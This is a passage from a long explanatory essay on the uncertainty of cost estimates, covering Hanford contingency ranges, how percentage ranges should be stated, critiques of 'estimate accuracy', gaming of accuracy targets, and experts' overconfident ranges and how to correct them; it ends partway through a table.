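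In his 2026 review, Rothwell estimated the spread of possible costs from the contingency allowed at Hanford in Washington State, where the US government made plutonium for nuclear weapons and now has to treat the waste. In 2023 the Department of Energy's analysts compared four options for finishing the treatment plants. They added 40% for management reserve and 15% for contingency to every option, without a probability analysis. Rothwell assumed that the combined 55% spanned an 80% interval of a skewed distribution, which implies a standard deviation of 23% of the expected cost. If it spanned a 70% interval, the standard deviation would be 29%.

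| Assumed interval | Costliest option, P5 to P95 | Cheapest option, P5 to P95 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | $9.2bn to $18.7bn | $4.0bn to $8.2bn |
| 70% | $8.2bn to $20.2bn | $3.6bn to $8.9bn |

The two options' ranges are separate in the first row and overlap in the second, so whether their costs differed by more than the uncertainty depended on a probability that nobody had stated. Under Rothwell's 2005 rule, the same 55% would imply a standard deviation of 55%, roughly twice either figure. Readers can't work out the spread from an allowance for risk unless its author explains how it was calculated.

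AACE advises against quoting a 100% range, one certain to contain the final cost, although some decision-makers would prefer it. A lognormal distribution has no upper limit, so its 100% range is infinite. The highest total in a simulation depends on how many trials the analyst runs. If the 80% interval is −50% to +100%, the highest of 1,000 simulated costs will typically be nearly six times the median, and the highest of 100,000 more than ten times. The simulation also covers only the risks the analyst entered, so the final cost could exceed its highest total.

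### Prices, risks and scope

Estimators treat inflation separately, and it can be larger than the range. For the most expensive Hanford option, the base cost was $8.5bn and the allowance for escalation was $3.9bn, or 46% of the base cost. A ±30% range around the base cost would not reach the total of $12.4bn. The Idaho figures clearly include inflation because the department gave them in "then-year dollars", the prices it expected to pay in the years when it would spend the money.

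A reader also needs to know which risks the range covers. Hollmann describes a method for project-specific risks, such as hitting rock while digging foundations. If there is a 20% chance of needing $50,000 of blasting, the estimator adds 20% of $50,000, or $10,000, to the contingency. This works when the cost could take many values, but if the risk is all or nothing, the $10,000 will be either too little or unnecessary. Hollmann advises offering management a separate reserve for the full cost of such a risk. The estimator should then list the risk as excluded from the range, because an owner who declines to fund the reserve still faces it.

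The method of calculating a range can leave out risks without anyone deciding to exclude them. In line-item ranging, the project team gives each line of the estimate a low and a high value and then runs a simulation. A new technology or an incomplete design does not appear as a line, so the simulation can miss the risk it brings. Hollmann cites research by IPA, the consultancy that Merrow founded, which found that this method produces a contingency of about 9%, give or take 4 percentage points, whatever risks the project faces.

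The range also depends on whose costs it describes. Hollmann considers ±10% somewhat more realistic for contractors than for owners, because a contractor's contingency has to cover only the work in the contract. The owner also bears the cost of changes to the contract and of events outside it, so a contractor's range will probably be too narrow for an owner.

Even the two ends of a range may describe different projects. Rothwell reports that a 2025 government document put the construction cost of Hanford's main treatment complex at between $10.1bn and $20.3bn, without explaining where either figure came from. The high figure includes a facility for pre-treating the waste, which the low figure apparently omits, so the $10.2bn gap partly reflects a choice about what to build. If the government decided not to build the facility, the $20.3bn would no longer apply, whereas the P90 of a single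 agreed scope remains possible until the work is done.

### Which figure to divide by

AACE's percentages express how far the final cost may differ from the estimate, according to a table note in the copy of its process-plant scheme in CanadaBuys' *Appendix E Annex 7.2 Classification System Cost Estimate Matrix* (2021). Researchers who study completed projects often use the cost ratio instead, which is the estimated cost divided by the final cost. Both measures are reasonable, but the same percentage means different things in each.

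Suppose a study finds that early estimates fell within 40% of final cost, meaning they were between 0.6 and 1.4 times the final cost. To find the possible final costs for a new estimate, a reader has to divide the estimate by these numbers. Dividing by 1.4 gives 0.71 times the estimate, and dividing by 0.6 gives 1.67 times, so the final cost lies between 29% below the estimate and 67% above it. For a $180m estimate, that is $129m to $300m. A reader who instead subtracted and added 40% of the estimate would get $108m to $252m and miss the top $48m of the range.

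| Estimates within this share of final cost | Lowest final cost, compared with the estimate | Highest final cost, compared with the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| ±10% | −9% | +11% |
| ±20% | −17% | +25% |
| ±30% | −23% | +43% |
| ±40% | −29% | +67% |
| ±50% | −33% | +100% |

A plus-or-minus range must state whether its percentages are of the estimate or of the final cost. The difference is small at ±10% and large at ±50%, so it matters mostly for early estimates. Expressing the range as a factor avoids the problem, because if the final cost is between half and twice the estimate, then the estimate is also between half and twice the final cost.

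To calculate an average overrun from ratios of estimated to final cost, a researcher has to convert each project's ratio to an overrun before averaging. Suppose an owner estimated two plants at $100m each, and one cost $100m and the other $200m. Their ratios are 1 and 0.5, which average 0.75. Inverting that average suggests that final costs were typically 33% above the estimates, but the average overrun was 50%.

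### Precision and measured error

An estimate of $152,437,000 is more precise than one of $152m, but it is not more accurate. Precision also refers to how closely repeated results agree. If five estimators scaled the solvent plant from the same existing plant with the same exponent, they would all arrive at about $152m, and the plant would still cost $200m. A narrow range is also precise, but the final cost may fall outside it.

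The National Academies' *Improving Project Management in the Department of Energy* (1999) describes a RAND chart of cost estimates made at successive stages of pioneer plant projects. On average, the estimates were too low and rose towards the final cost. The range one standard deviation either side of the estimate should have had about a two-thirds chance of containing the final cost, but it did not reach that cost until late in the project.

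"Accuracy" can also refer to either a forecast or a result. In its guidance on risk analysis, AACE International uses the word as shorthand for an estimate's uncertainty, which exists only while the final cost is unknown. Its 2021 guideline covers this expected accuracy and excludes the comparison of estimates with actual results. Once a project is finished, its estimate has a single known error. The solvent plant's funded estimate of $180m had an 80% interval of −17% to +33%, and the final cost was 11% higher than the estimate.

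The 11% doesn't show that the range was right, because the final cost would also have fallen within a range twice as wide. A final cost of $250m wouldn't have shown that the range was wrong either, because an 80% interval should miss one time in five. To test the range, an owner would need many estimates made in the same way. If about 80 out of 100 final costs fell within their intervals, the ranges would be well calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities matched the observed frequencies. A company that advertises an accuracy of ±10% should therefore explain whether it is predicting its next project or reporting its past ones.

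### Stating the range in money

AACE prefers to give the range as absolute amounts with a stated confidence interval. For its example project, the estimator would report a 90% chance that the final cost will be between $85m and $103m. These amounts stay the same whether the company funds the project at $93m or $96m, and they avoid the error of calculating a percentage from the wrong base.

A full statement for the solvent plant could read: "At today's prices, there is an 80% chance that a plant with an output of 200,000 tonnes a year, built to the agreed design, will cost between $150m and $240m. The requested $180m includes $20m of contingency and has a 50% chance of being enough. The range excludes inflation, changes in capacity and natural disasters." An estimator can add a chart of cumulative probability against cost, which GAO calls an S curve, so that managers can find the chance of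 staying within any budget.

Percentages remain useful for comparing projects of different sizes, because an interval $90m wide is a serious uncertainty for the solvent plant but a trivial one for Hanford. If the estimator gives percentages, −17% to +33% should appear beside the $180m and the 80%, so that readers can convert the range back into money.

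## Dysert's case against "estimate accuracy"

A full statement for the solvent plant needs a cost range, a probability and a list of exclusions, but not the word "accurate". Larry Dysert, a cost consultant who later co-wrote the 2011 version of AACE's process-plant scheme, thought the word caused confusion. His paper *Is Estimate Accuracy an Oxymoron?* first appeared in AACE's 2006 *Transactions*, and his firm, Conquest Consulting Group, still offers it as a free download. He wrote that "estimate accuracy" can be considered a contradiction in terms, and that ten professionals will often hold ten different views of it.

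### From a prediction to a range

Dysert began with the definition of an estimate, which AACE at the time described as an evaluation of the elements of a project within an agreed scope. He thought this left out uncertainty, and preferred to call an estimate a prediction of a project's probable costs. Unlike an evaluation, which anyone can check at once by going through its parts, a prediction cannot be checked until the result is known. AACE's current definition is close to his.

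Predictions depend on assumptions, so they contain some error. Dysert argued that because any figure has some chance of being too low and some chance of being too high, an estimate is a range of possible costs, each with its own probability. A single figure is one cost chosen from that range.

The owner of the solvent plant could fund it at $160m, $180m or $240m, and all three figures come from the same ten possible costs. It makes little sense to ask how accurate the $240m is. The owner would choose that figure because the final cost has a 90% chance of not exceeding it, so a large gap between the two is likely and would not mean the estimator had done poor work.

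Dysert's later work applies this reasoning to the published percentages. Conquest Consulting Group's *Project Control Summit 2024* announced a talk by him. Project Control Academy's post *Cost Estimating Best Practices To Enhance Decision-Making* has the same title as the talk and opens much like the announcement, so it evidently gives his view. According to the post, the only certain thing about a single figure is that the final cost will differ from it, and an estimate's risks determine its accuracy range. If so, two estimates of the same class can need very different ranges, and no single percentage fits the whole class. The 2011 scheme follows the same logic by giving a range of ranges.

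Standard percentages can still have a meaning. Rothwell showed that a standard range implies a definite spread of costs once someone attaches a confidence level to it. The percentages can also be useful when an estimator knows almost nothing about a plant except its class, because the usual spread for that class is then better than a guess. Once the estimator learns that the process is untried or the site is remote, the usual spread no longer fits. Dysert's conclusion is therefore strongest for projects with known unusual features.

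He makes a stronger claim in his title, and others have made it on simpler grounds. In *Secrets to creating the elusive 'accurate estimate'*, Gray concluded that there is no such thing as an accurate estimate, because one dictionary sense of "accurate" includes "flawless" and "exact", while one sense of "estimate" is an opinion or guess. But people call a kitchen scale accurate without expecting it to be exact, and they call a prediction accurate if the result is close to it. The solvent plant cost 6% more than its budget estimate, and most people would call that estimate accurate.

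Dysert did not stop using the word "accuracy" either. The 2011 scheme has a column of accuracy ranges, and the post recommends preparing estimates "of sufficient accuracy for the decision at hand". His argument works better as a point about timing. When the owner has to decide, the final cost does not exist yet, so nobody can measure how close the estimate is, and the estimator can offer only probabilities.

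### Close once, or reliable over many estimates

Accuracy can describe one estimate or many. A manager who calls an estimate accurate may mean that it came close to the final cost of one project, while an estimator may mean that the errors across many estimates of the same kind have a narrow spread.

An estimator can do well in one sense and badly in the other. Suppose ten projects all overrun one estimator's figures by between 28% and 32%. The errors have a narrow spread, and an owner who knew the pattern could correct for it by adding 30% to every estimate, yet all ten managers would call their estimates inaccurate. If another estimator's estimates were scattered evenly between 30% too low and 30% too high, a few managers would be pleased, but nobody could correct the errors in advance. Training slides from Simula, a Norwegian research laboratory, list consistent bias and overconfidence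 as the faults to avoid, and state that costs should exceed a 50% estimate half the time.

Software specialists independently reached much the same view as Dysert. P. G. Armour, who wrote a column on the software business, had already called the accurate estimate an oxymoron in *Ten Unmyths of Project Estimation* (2002). In *The Inaccurate Conception* (2008), a column in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, he compared estimates with weather forecasts. A forecast of a 40% chance of rain cannot be judged by whether it rains that day, only by whether it rains on about 40% of the days given that forecast.

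Armour did not always keep to this principle. He described a project that its owners had committed to despite an estimated 20% chance of success. When it failed, he argued that the estimate had been accurate, and that success could have counted as a sign that it was wrong. But an event with a 20% chance happens one time in five, so success would have been only weak evidence against the estimate. Failure had an 80% chance if the estimate was right and a 50% chance if the project was really as likely to succeed as to fail, so the failure favours his estimate over that alternative by only 1.6 to 1.

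Many projects together provide a better test, but it takes more of them than most owners expect. Suppose an owner compares the final costs of ten projects with their 80% intervals. If each interval really has an 80% chance of containing the final cost, at least eight of the ten will contain it about two-thirds of the time. If the chance is only 70%, at least eight will still do so nearly four times in ten, and if it is 50%, about once in eighteen. Ten projects can therefore reveal severe overconfidence but not moderate overconfidence.

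Plant Engineering's *Improve cost estimating accuracy* objects that manufacturers carry out relatively few projects, each of them unique, and so lack enough reliable data for a valid statistical analysis. But an 80% interval should have an 80% chance of containing the final cost, whether the project is a pumping station or a refinery. An owner can therefore count how many final costs fall inside their intervals across different kinds of project, and several owners can pool their results. In the chart of RAND's pioneer plants described by the National Academies, the ranges failed a test of this kind until late in the projects.

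A range can pass such a test without being useful. Armour pointed out that every software project takes somewhere between a few weeks and a few decades. An estimator who said only that would always be right, but nobody could use the answer to make a decision. A good range is as narrow as the estimator can make it while still containing the final cost as often as they say it will.

Even a simple comparison of two estimates depends on the measure of error. Software researchers have often expressed error as a share of the actual effort. Jørgensen, in *A Critique of How We Measure and Interpret the Accuracy*, gives the example of a job estimated at 1,000 hours. If it takes 3,000 hours, the error is 67%. If it takes 590 hours, the error is 69%, so by this measure the estimate was more accurate when the job took three times as long as planned. This happens because an underestimate can never be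 wrong by more than 100% of the actual effort, while an overestimate has no such limit.

Jørgensen also found that software professionals used "estimate" for several things, including the planned effort, the budget, the most likely effort and the effort with a 50% chance of being enough. They often did not say which they meant, and some did not know. Grimstad, Jørgensen and Moløkken-Østvold (2005) found the same vagueness in software engineering textbooks and research papers. A 30% overrun is serious if the estimate was the budget, but it may cause no trouble if the estimate was the most likely figure and the manager had added a large enough buffer. Jørgensen seriously doubted the usefulness of surveys that do not establish which meaning applies, and thought most surveys, his own included, might have this fault.

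### When the project changes to fit the estimate

Unlike a weather forecast, an estimate can affect the outcome it predicts. Jørgensen gives the example of a software supplier who estimates a job at 1,000 hours and sets the price accordingly. Once the work begins, the supplier sees that it will take far longer. To avoid a large loss, the supplier spends less time making the software robust, easy to use and easy to maintain, and the client may not notice until much later. These cuts bring the actual hours closer to the estimate, so its measured accuracy improves even though the product is worse.

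The product can also grow to fit the estimate. One project manager told Jørgensen that overestimating a job by 20% was much more accurate than underestimating by 20%. A manager with hours to spare could easily have used them up and matched the estimate exactly, but a manager who had run over could not. On a purely numerical measure, the two errors are equal.

The owner of the solvent plant could produce the same effect. If the cost were heading for $200m against a funded $180m, the owner could leave out a spare compressor and some storage tanks and finish on $180m. The estimate would look perfect in the records, but the plant would stop more often than the one the estimator had priced. Comparing costs also misses unintended shortfalls in a plant's performance. More than half the plants in the RAND study failed to reach their production goals in the second six months after start-up.

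The agreed scope partly solves the problem, because an estimator can answer only for the project described. But estimators could use this as an excuse by calling every unpleasant surprise a change in scope. The Project Control Academy post limits that excuse by making the owner's estimator responsible for everything the plant needs to meet its business purpose, including requirements nobody has yet written down.

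Researchers can also correct for changes in scope. Merrow and colleagues adjusted their estimates for such changes and still found large errors. They concluded that scope changes, unexpected inflation, new regulations, bad weather and strikes were not the main causes of underestimation, although many people in the industry believed they were. Changes in scope therefore make accuracy harder to measure in process plants, but they do not explain away the poor record.

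The correction is probably harder in software. A researcher can compare a plant's capacity with the capacity in the estimate, but skipped tests and untidy code are hard to see and price. Jørgensen thinks that adjusting the actual effort for differences between the specified and delivered product can reduce the problem but will seldom remove it. Laboratory comparisons avoid the problem by using finished projects, whose size and features can no longer change, so a model that performs well in them may do worse on live projects.

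### Risk and the quality of the estimating

Hollmann writes that accuracy is "not a measure of estimate quality, it is a measure of risk", although owners tend to blame the estimator for an inaccurate estimate. An estimator can count every pipe correctly and still miss the final cost because the plant's process later fails, while a careless estimate for a copy of an existing plant can be close to the final cost. AACE sorts the risks into three types because estimators need a different method for each.

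| Type of risk | Where it comes from | Example for the solvent plant | How estimators price it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic | Lasting features of the project or its owner | Nobody has run the process at this size | From the record of past projects |
| Project-specific | Events or conditions peculiar to one project | Rock under the foundations | From the team's view of the chance and the cost |
| Escalation | Changes in price levels across the economy | Steel becomes dearer before the company orders the reactor | Separately, from the expected movement of prices |

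A project team can discuss the chance of hitting rock and the cost of blasting it more easily than the effects of an incomplete design, which are spread over the whole plant. Hollmann argues that only past projects can show what systemic risks like this cost. He recommends calculating an average contingency with an equation fitted to completed projects. The equation starts from a constant and adds weighted scores for the project's definition, its complexity and the likely bias of the estimate.

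The RAND study supports the view that features of the project drive the error. Three factors explained most of the variation in the study's cost estimates: how far the technology departed from earlier plants, how well the owner had defined the project and its site, and how complex the plant was. Owners could know all three early. Two estimates prepared with equal care can therefore need very different ranges.

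Hollmann noted that the ±10% companies often quote at approval covers only the measuring and pricing. A manager who treats it as a forecast of the final cost will be misled even if the estimator did nothing wrong.

Evidence suggests that the quality of the estimating matters too. *Predicting Accuracy of Early Cost Estimates Using Factor Analysis and Multivariate Regression*, published in 2003, presents a scoring method that project teams can use to predict how accurate their estimates will be. Of the 11 factors tested, five were statistically significant. The most important was the basic process design, which fits Hollmann's view, but the next two were the team's experience and cost information, and the time allowed to prepare the estimate. Site requirements and the bidding and labour climate were the least important of the five.

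The Construction Industry Institute describes a tool that lets users find completed projects to compare with an early estimate and shows their estimate scores beside the contingency. Its researchers hypothesized that an experienced team and good procedures improve an estimate at various levels of definition.

Hollmann's full position is milder than his slogan. He counts the team's competence and the quality of its cost data among the sources of risk, and says only that accuracy is *for the most part* not a measure of the base estimate's quality. The disagreement is about how much the estimating contributes to accuracy, and neither position justifies judging an estimator by one result.

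Bad reasoning can also produce an accurate estimate. Jørgensen studied 28 software professionals who estimated the effort of projects and maintenance tasks. For one task he gave them only its size and the type of software, so they had to rely on records of earlier work. Most based their estimates on the most similar earlier task, the average of five earlier tasks of the same type, or a mixture of the two. A few assumed that the programmers would write more than 2,000 lines of code per month of work, which was hard to defend from the records. Their estimates were the closest, because the actual figure was 2,333 lines. Armour calls such an estimate lucky, because the overlooked things that slow a project down happen to balance the overlooked things that speed it up.

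Jørgensen therefore recommends judging the method as well as the result. A sound estimator uses the factors that have affected effort in the past and ignores those that have not. When uncertainty is high, the estimator moves towards the average for similar work, and does not assume that the team will do better than before without a strong reason. The standard in the Project Control Academy post is that an estimate should be comprehensive, appropriate to the decision and reasonable. An owner can check most of this before building anything. Judging the reasoning is still difficult, because an estimator may be influenced by an irrelevant fact and sincerely deny it.

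In *What Is a 'Good' Estimate?*, Armour also suggests rerunning the estimate after the project, as a check, with the facts that nobody knew at the start. For example, if managers temporarily moved the whole staff to deal with an emergency, the estimator could include the interruption and see whether the new figure matched the result. This can show whether the method handles known facts properly, but not whether the original range was wide enough, because an estimator who may add any surprise afterwards can make almost any estimate fit.

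### What happens when accuracy becomes a target

Jørgensen knew of a company that rewarded the project leaders with the most accurate estimates. Estimates went up and productivity fell, because the leaders had realised they could give a high figure, finish the necessary work and spend the remaining hours improving the product. This was sensible for each leader, but the company paid for features it might not have wanted.

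Armour met a senior executive at a software consultancy who insisted on holding project managers to within 10% of their own estimates. Armour thought no one could estimate that accurately early in a project, when estimates usually range from a quarter to four times the final result. He expected the managers to pad their figures. Senior managers often look for padding and remove it, which makes the project riskier again.

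The table below uses the ten possible costs of the solvent plant to show what such a rule rewards. Here the rule requires the final cost to be within 10% of the estimate. In the second column, the managers return any money they do not need, and in the other two they spend just enough extra to reach the lower limit.

| Estimate | Chance of meeting the rule if they return spare money | Chance if they spend up to the lower limit | Average extra spending |
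|---|---|---|---|
| $180m | 40% | 60% | $1.4m |
| $200m | 40% | 80% | $6.8m |
| $240m | 10% | 90% | $29.4m |

The managers do best under the rule by asking for $240m and spending at least $216m whatever happens. Their estimates then look excellent, and the plant costs the owner 15% more on average. No honest estimate for this plant would have more than a 50% chance of meeting the rule.

Hollmann reports something similar in real companies. The companies with the most predictable costs tend to request too much money and then spend the excess, which can make their projects cost 5–20% more on average than those of less predictable but more disciplined companies. Small projects at existing plants often come in under budget, partly because a local engineer with many short jobs cannot spend weeks arguing for more money to cover an overrun. If the engineer returns the surplus, the company loses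 only the use of the money for a while. An owner who demanded closer estimates from that engineer might simply get less money back.

Correcting estimates from above does not necessarily help. Jørgensen points out that if project leaders know head office will add 30% to every figure, they may take 30% off beforehand, or accept the extra money and build something larger.

A target can also distort the range itself. Suppose the solvent company expects every project to have a range of −10% to +15%, but the risk analysis gives the new plant an 80% interval of −17% to +33%. Only five of the plant's ten possible costs fall between 10% below and 15% above the $180m estimate. An owner who relabelled the target as an 80% interval would expect the final cost to fall outside it one time in five, but it would do so half the time.

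The analysis can move towards the target without anyone lying, because a team that knows the expected answer may check the assumptions that widen the range more closely than those that narrow it. Hollmann warns that an estimator whose high figure stops a project may suffer in performance reviews, and that in a weak economy the whole team may lose their jobs. Some teams produce narrow ranges even without pressure, because line-item ranging gives much the same narrow range for every project. Hollmann (2012), in *Estimate Accuracy*, compared more than 50 years of research on actual costs with what managers commonly expected, and called the expectations unrealistic.

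An owner who wants a narrower range than the analysis gives can pay for more design work, choose a proven process or move to a better-known site, since each changes the risk. The owner can also accept the range if the plant would still be profitable at the high end. In *Ten Unmyths*, Armour argues that an estimate only has to be close enough to prevent really bad decisions. He later added that a rough, quick estimate that stops a hopeless project can be worth more than an expensive estimate that justifies a doubtful project.

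He proposed that managers aim for an accurate commitment instead of an accurate estimate. The commitment is the figure they promise to meet, chosen from the estimated range according to how much risk they want to take. For one client, Armour calculated that a large project had a 65% chance of staying within its proposed budget. The project manager, who had expected a lower chance, asked whether the company could quote a lower price. Armour answered that it could, if it accepted a higher risk of overrunning.

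## How well experts judge their own uncertainty

An owner who wants a cost range for a particular plant usually asks the people who know it best, such as an estimator, a process engineer or a construction manager, for a low, a likely and a high cost. An analyst then turns the three figures into a probability distribution. The range is only as reliable as these people's judgement of how wrong they might be. Researchers have tested this kind of judgement since the 1960s, and most of them found that people's ranges were too narrow.

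### A low, a likely and a high value

*Into the Unknown* (Nolan, Pickard and Beasley, 2025) uses a drive to the airport to explain why a likely value is not enough. Travellers who expect a two-hour drive would leave much earlier if the worst case were ten hours than if it were two and a half.

Analysts often treat the three values as a triangle. The probability rises in a straight line from zero at the low value to a peak at the likely value, then falls in a straight line to zero at the high value. If an engineer gives $170m, $180m and $200m for the solvent plant, the average is the sum of the three values divided by three, or $183m, and a cost above $200m is impossible. But an engineer who meant $200m as a P90 sees a 10% chance that the plant will cost more, so the analyst has to ask whether the high value is a P90 or a maximum.

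A careful analyst first agrees with the expert what the cost covers, and asks how the work could go badly before asking for any numbers. Braxton and Coleman (2011), in *Understatement of Risk and Uncertainty by Subject Matter Experts (SMEs)*, advise against discussing the answers until every expert has given one, because experts easily drift towards a figure someone else has mentioned. Analysts sometimes also have to adjust the answers. One expert put the P20 of a risk at zero, the P50 at $0.9m and the P80 at $3.6m, but no triangular distribution has those percentiles. Braxton and Coleman used $0.9m as the likely value and preserved the P80, which mattered most for that analysis.

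Combining several experts' estimates can also distort the range. Suppose two engineers each give the solvent plant a cost distribution with a standard deviation of $10m, one centred on $170m and the other on $190m. If the simulation draws a cost from each and averages the two, the combined standard deviation falls to $7m, so the engineers seem more certain together than either does alone, even though they disagree. Braxton and Coleman reject this method. They recommend averaging the two low values, the two likely values and the two high values if the engineers are describing the same plant, which keeps the standard deviation at $10m. If the engineers may have different plants in mind, for example with and without a cooling system, the simulation should pick one engineer at random in each trial, which gives a standard deviation of $14m.

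### How often the ranges contain the result

The usual test counts how often the true value falls inside an expert's stated range. *Production Forecasting*, a study of predicted oil output, distinguishes two faults that can occur separately. Forecasters are overconfident if far fewer than 80% of outcomes fall between their P10 and P90, and optimistic or pessimistic if their average forecast differs from the average outcome.

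In one of the earliest tests, in 1969, Alpert and Raiffa asked people for ranges from the 25th to the 75th percentile. Half the true values should have fallen inside these ranges, but according to *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025), twice as many fell outside as inside. Capen described the same difficulty to petroleum engineers in 1976. According to JPT's *Industry Needs Re-Education in Uncertainty Assessment*, the oil industry still cannot assess uncertainty reliably, although a search finds more than 53,000 papers that mention uncertainty or risk. The problem is not confined to engineers. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) examines overconfidence among some 2,000 national security officials.

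The best evidence on working estimators comes from software, where tasks finish quickly enough for researchers to compare estimated ranges with results. The table draws on *Better Sure than Safe?* by Jørgensen, Teigen and Moløkken, which also reports Connolly and Dean's earlier test of student programmers. It also draws on Jørgensen's *Evaluating probabilistic software development effort estimates* (2019) and Braxton and Coleman's survey of their colleagues at a cost-analysis firm.

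| Who gave the ranges | What they estimated | Share that should fall inside | Share that did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student programmers | Small programming tasks | 98% | about 60% |
| Teams on 13 student projects | 195 activities in their own projects | 90% | 62% |
| Staff on 3 company projects | 49 activities in their own projects | nearly all | 21% to 44% |
| 20 software professionals | One finished project that was new to them | 90% | 10% |
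| 14 software professionals | 30 finished maintenance tasks | 90% | 66% |
| 29 staff of a cost-analysis firm | 17 general-knowledge questions | "reasonably sure" | 41% |

The 20 professionals in the fourth row worked for an e-commerce developer and read the specification of a job that had taken about 2,400 hours. Each gave a most likely figure and a 90% range. All 20 most likely figures were too low. One project manager estimated 300 hours, with a range of 268 to 332. Only two people gave ranges that reached 2,400 hours, and both were engagement managers, who handled contracts and customers. None of the project managers or developers did, although they knew most about the work. Because all 20 ranges were for the same project, bad luck on that project would have made nearly everyone miss. But the project's leader recalled no exceptional problems, and a 90% range ought to cover most ordinary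 ones.

Companies seldom keep the records needed to check estimated ranges against actual results. Jørgensen and colleagues looked at more than 100 projects in six organisations. About 30% had ranges for individual activities, but only three projects had recorded actual hours in a form that could be compared with the ranges. Those three had low hit rates, meaning that the actual hours often fell outside the ranges, but they may not be typical and are weak evidence about the industry. The missing records matter more, because people who never see their hit rate have no reason to think it is poor.

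Braxton and Coleman asked colleagues questions such as the height of Mount McKinley. Only two of the 29 gave ranges that contained more than two-thirds of the answers. In a second round, which also asked about future events such as the next day's golf scores, people did about as well on questions about the future as on those about the past. Those who rated themselves expert in risk assessment scored within one percentage point of everyone else. The participants were cost analysts, but most of the questions were outside their work. The software tests are closer to what an estimator does, although estimating a task of a few hours has little in common with estimating a chemical plant.

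### Why the ranges come out narrow

People seem to give ranges of about the same width whatever probability they are asked for. Jørgensen and colleagues gave 105 students the same programming task and asked different groups for a 50%, 75%, 90% or 99% range. The median width was 80% of the estimate in the 50% group and 70% in the other three. If the 50% group's range was the right width and the hours follow a normal distribution, the 99% range should have been more than 300% of the estimate. Each student saw only one percentage, as estimators usually do. A student asked for ranges at two percentages would probably have made the higher-probability range wider.

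Managers also prefer developers who give narrow ranges. The same researchers showed 37 software professionals with some management experience the records of two developers, both of whom claimed 90% confidence. One gave narrow ranges that contained three of five results, and the other gave wide ranges that contained four. Thirty-five preferred the developer with the narrow ranges, and 29 thought that developer knew more about the tasks, although more of them thought the other developer understood the uncertainty better. One developer told the researchers that a very wide range would look like "a total lack of competence".

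Technical knowledge can make matters worse. The developers in the 2,400-hour test broke the job into detailed pieces and added them up, so they left out whatever they had not thought of. Managers with less technical knowledge were more inclined to compare the whole job with earlier ones. Kahneman and Lovallo called these approaches the inside view and the outside view.

Some groups judge their uncertainty well, including weather forecasters, expert bridge players and people who bet on horse races. They all make many similar predictions and quickly learn the results, whereas the estimator of the solvent plant would wait years for a single result.

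### Studies in which confidence tracked error

Rolls-Royce engineers reached a more favourable conclusion in *Fortune Telling, Estimating and Systems Engineering* (Beasley, Nolan and colleagues, 2017), presented at a symposium of INCOSE, the professional body for systems engineers. They asked people to guess quantities and score their confidence in each guess from 0 to 100. The average error fell steadily as confidence rose, and confidence accounted for about 80% of the variation in average error between confidence levels. Confidence matched accuracy for 65% of people, while 28% were underconfident and only 1% were overconfident. A follow-up, *The Good, The Bad & The Ugly* (Russell, Nolan and colleagues, 2019), classed 82% of people as calibrated, 10% as underconfident and 8% as overconfident.

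These results conflict with the interval studies less than they seem to. A confidence score of 50 does not correspond to any particular error, so the researchers had to decide which errors matched which scores. The largest group in the 2019 data, 61 people, counted as calibrated with an average confidence between 40 and 50 and errors in a band from 62% below the right answer to 160% above it. They knew they were unsure, but none of them had to give a range around their estimate, and a contingency calculation needs the width of that range.

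The 80% also describes averages over many guesses at each confidence level, and single guesses vary far more. General-knowledge questions also differ greatly in difficulty. In the 2019 study, guesses at the length of the Nile ranged from 4 to 415,000 miles, and people can easily tell that they know their own city better than they know the Nile. Tasks within one software company are more alike, and there Jørgensen and colleagues found no significant link between the width of a range and the error of the estimate.

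Russell and colleagues also used a yes-or-no quiz, scored by dividing a person's total confidence by the percentage of correct answers. Someone who knows nothing and honestly reports zero confidence will still get about half the answers right by guessing, and so scores as underconfident. This kind of test therefore understates overconfidence among people who know little.

*The Art of Judgment* (2020) reports that when people had to give a minimum and a maximum for general-knowledge questions, 66% of them gave ranges that were too narrow. People can apparently sense which of their guesses are less certain but still be poor at turning that sense into a range.

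Both kinds of study found that people guess too low more often than too high. Beasley and colleagues found that this tendency grows with doubt. In their study, 78% of the least confident guesses were too low, compared with 55% of those that people called certain. Estimators make early cost estimates when doubt is greatest, so their most likely value may need correcting as well as their range.

### Correcting an expert's range

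One way to reduce overconfidence is to give experts a range and ask how likely it is to contain the actual figure. In Jørgensen's 2019 comparison, 14 professionals gave a 90% range for each of 30 maintenance tasks, while another 14 gave the probability that the actual hours would fall between half and double their most likely figure. The first group's ranges contained the actual hours 24 percentage points less often than the stated 90%. When the second group's probabilities were converted to 90% ranges, the shortfall was 2 points. The second group's ranges were wider, at 138% of their midpoint against 112%. Neither group gave wider ranges to the tasks it estimated less accurately, so the method did not help experts identify the risky tasks.

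Feedback helps more slowly. Jørgensen and Moløkken's *Eliminating Over-Confidence in Software Development Effort Estimates* summarises the same experiment for 12 people who gave 90% ranges and learned the actual hours after every task. Their ranges contained the actual hours for 64% of the first ten tasks, 70% of the next ten and 81% of the last ten. Braxton and Coleman marked the first survey for colleagues who attended a training session. In the second survey, those colleagues hit 65%, compared with 45% for those who had not attended. Attendance was not random, so some of the gap may be because keener or abler colleagues chose to attend.

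Jørgensen and Moløkken also tested whether remembering past errors would lead estimators to give wider ranges. Nineteen teams at a Norwegian software company estimated the same web project and gave a minimum and a maximum as percentages of their most likely figure. Nine of the teams first wrote down how far off the company's estimates for similar projects had been.

| Average of the teams' answers | Minimum | Maximum |
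|---|---|---|
| 10 teams without the exercise | 71% | 150% |
| 9 teams that recalled past errors | 88% | 146% |

The exercise made the ranges narrower. Teams that remembered few projects finishing far below their estimates raised the minimum, but most did not raise the maximum to match the overruns they had just listed. One team recalled that 45% of similar projects had finished at more than double their estimates, yet set its maximum at 120% of its estimate. The researchers suspected that teams thought themselves better than average or wanted to look skilled. They recommended detailed instructions for turning the record into a range and a trained facilitator to make sure teams followed them.

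Braxton and Coleman's correction needs no cooperation from the expert. Their rule is to multiply the distance from the likely value to each end by about 2.5. It rests on the geometry of the triangle. If a symmetrical triangle's middle section holds a share h of the probability, the full triangle is wider than that section by a factor of

1 / (1 − √(1 − h))

Earlier studies suggested that people asked for a minimum and maximum give roughly the P20 and P80, a range that holds 60% of the probability. The formula gives 2.7 for that range, and about 2.5 if people give one standard deviation either side.

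For the solvent plant, the correction widens the engineer's range from $170m–$200m to $155m–$230m and leaves the middle estimate at $180m. The original range contains four of the plant's ten possible costs. The corrected range contains seven, so it is still too narrow to be a true minimum and maximum.

The right factor also depends on what the expert thought the question meant. After the first survey, 21 of Braxton and Coleman's colleagues said what kind of range they thought they had given.

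| Range they believed they gave | People | Should contain | Did contain | Widening needed |
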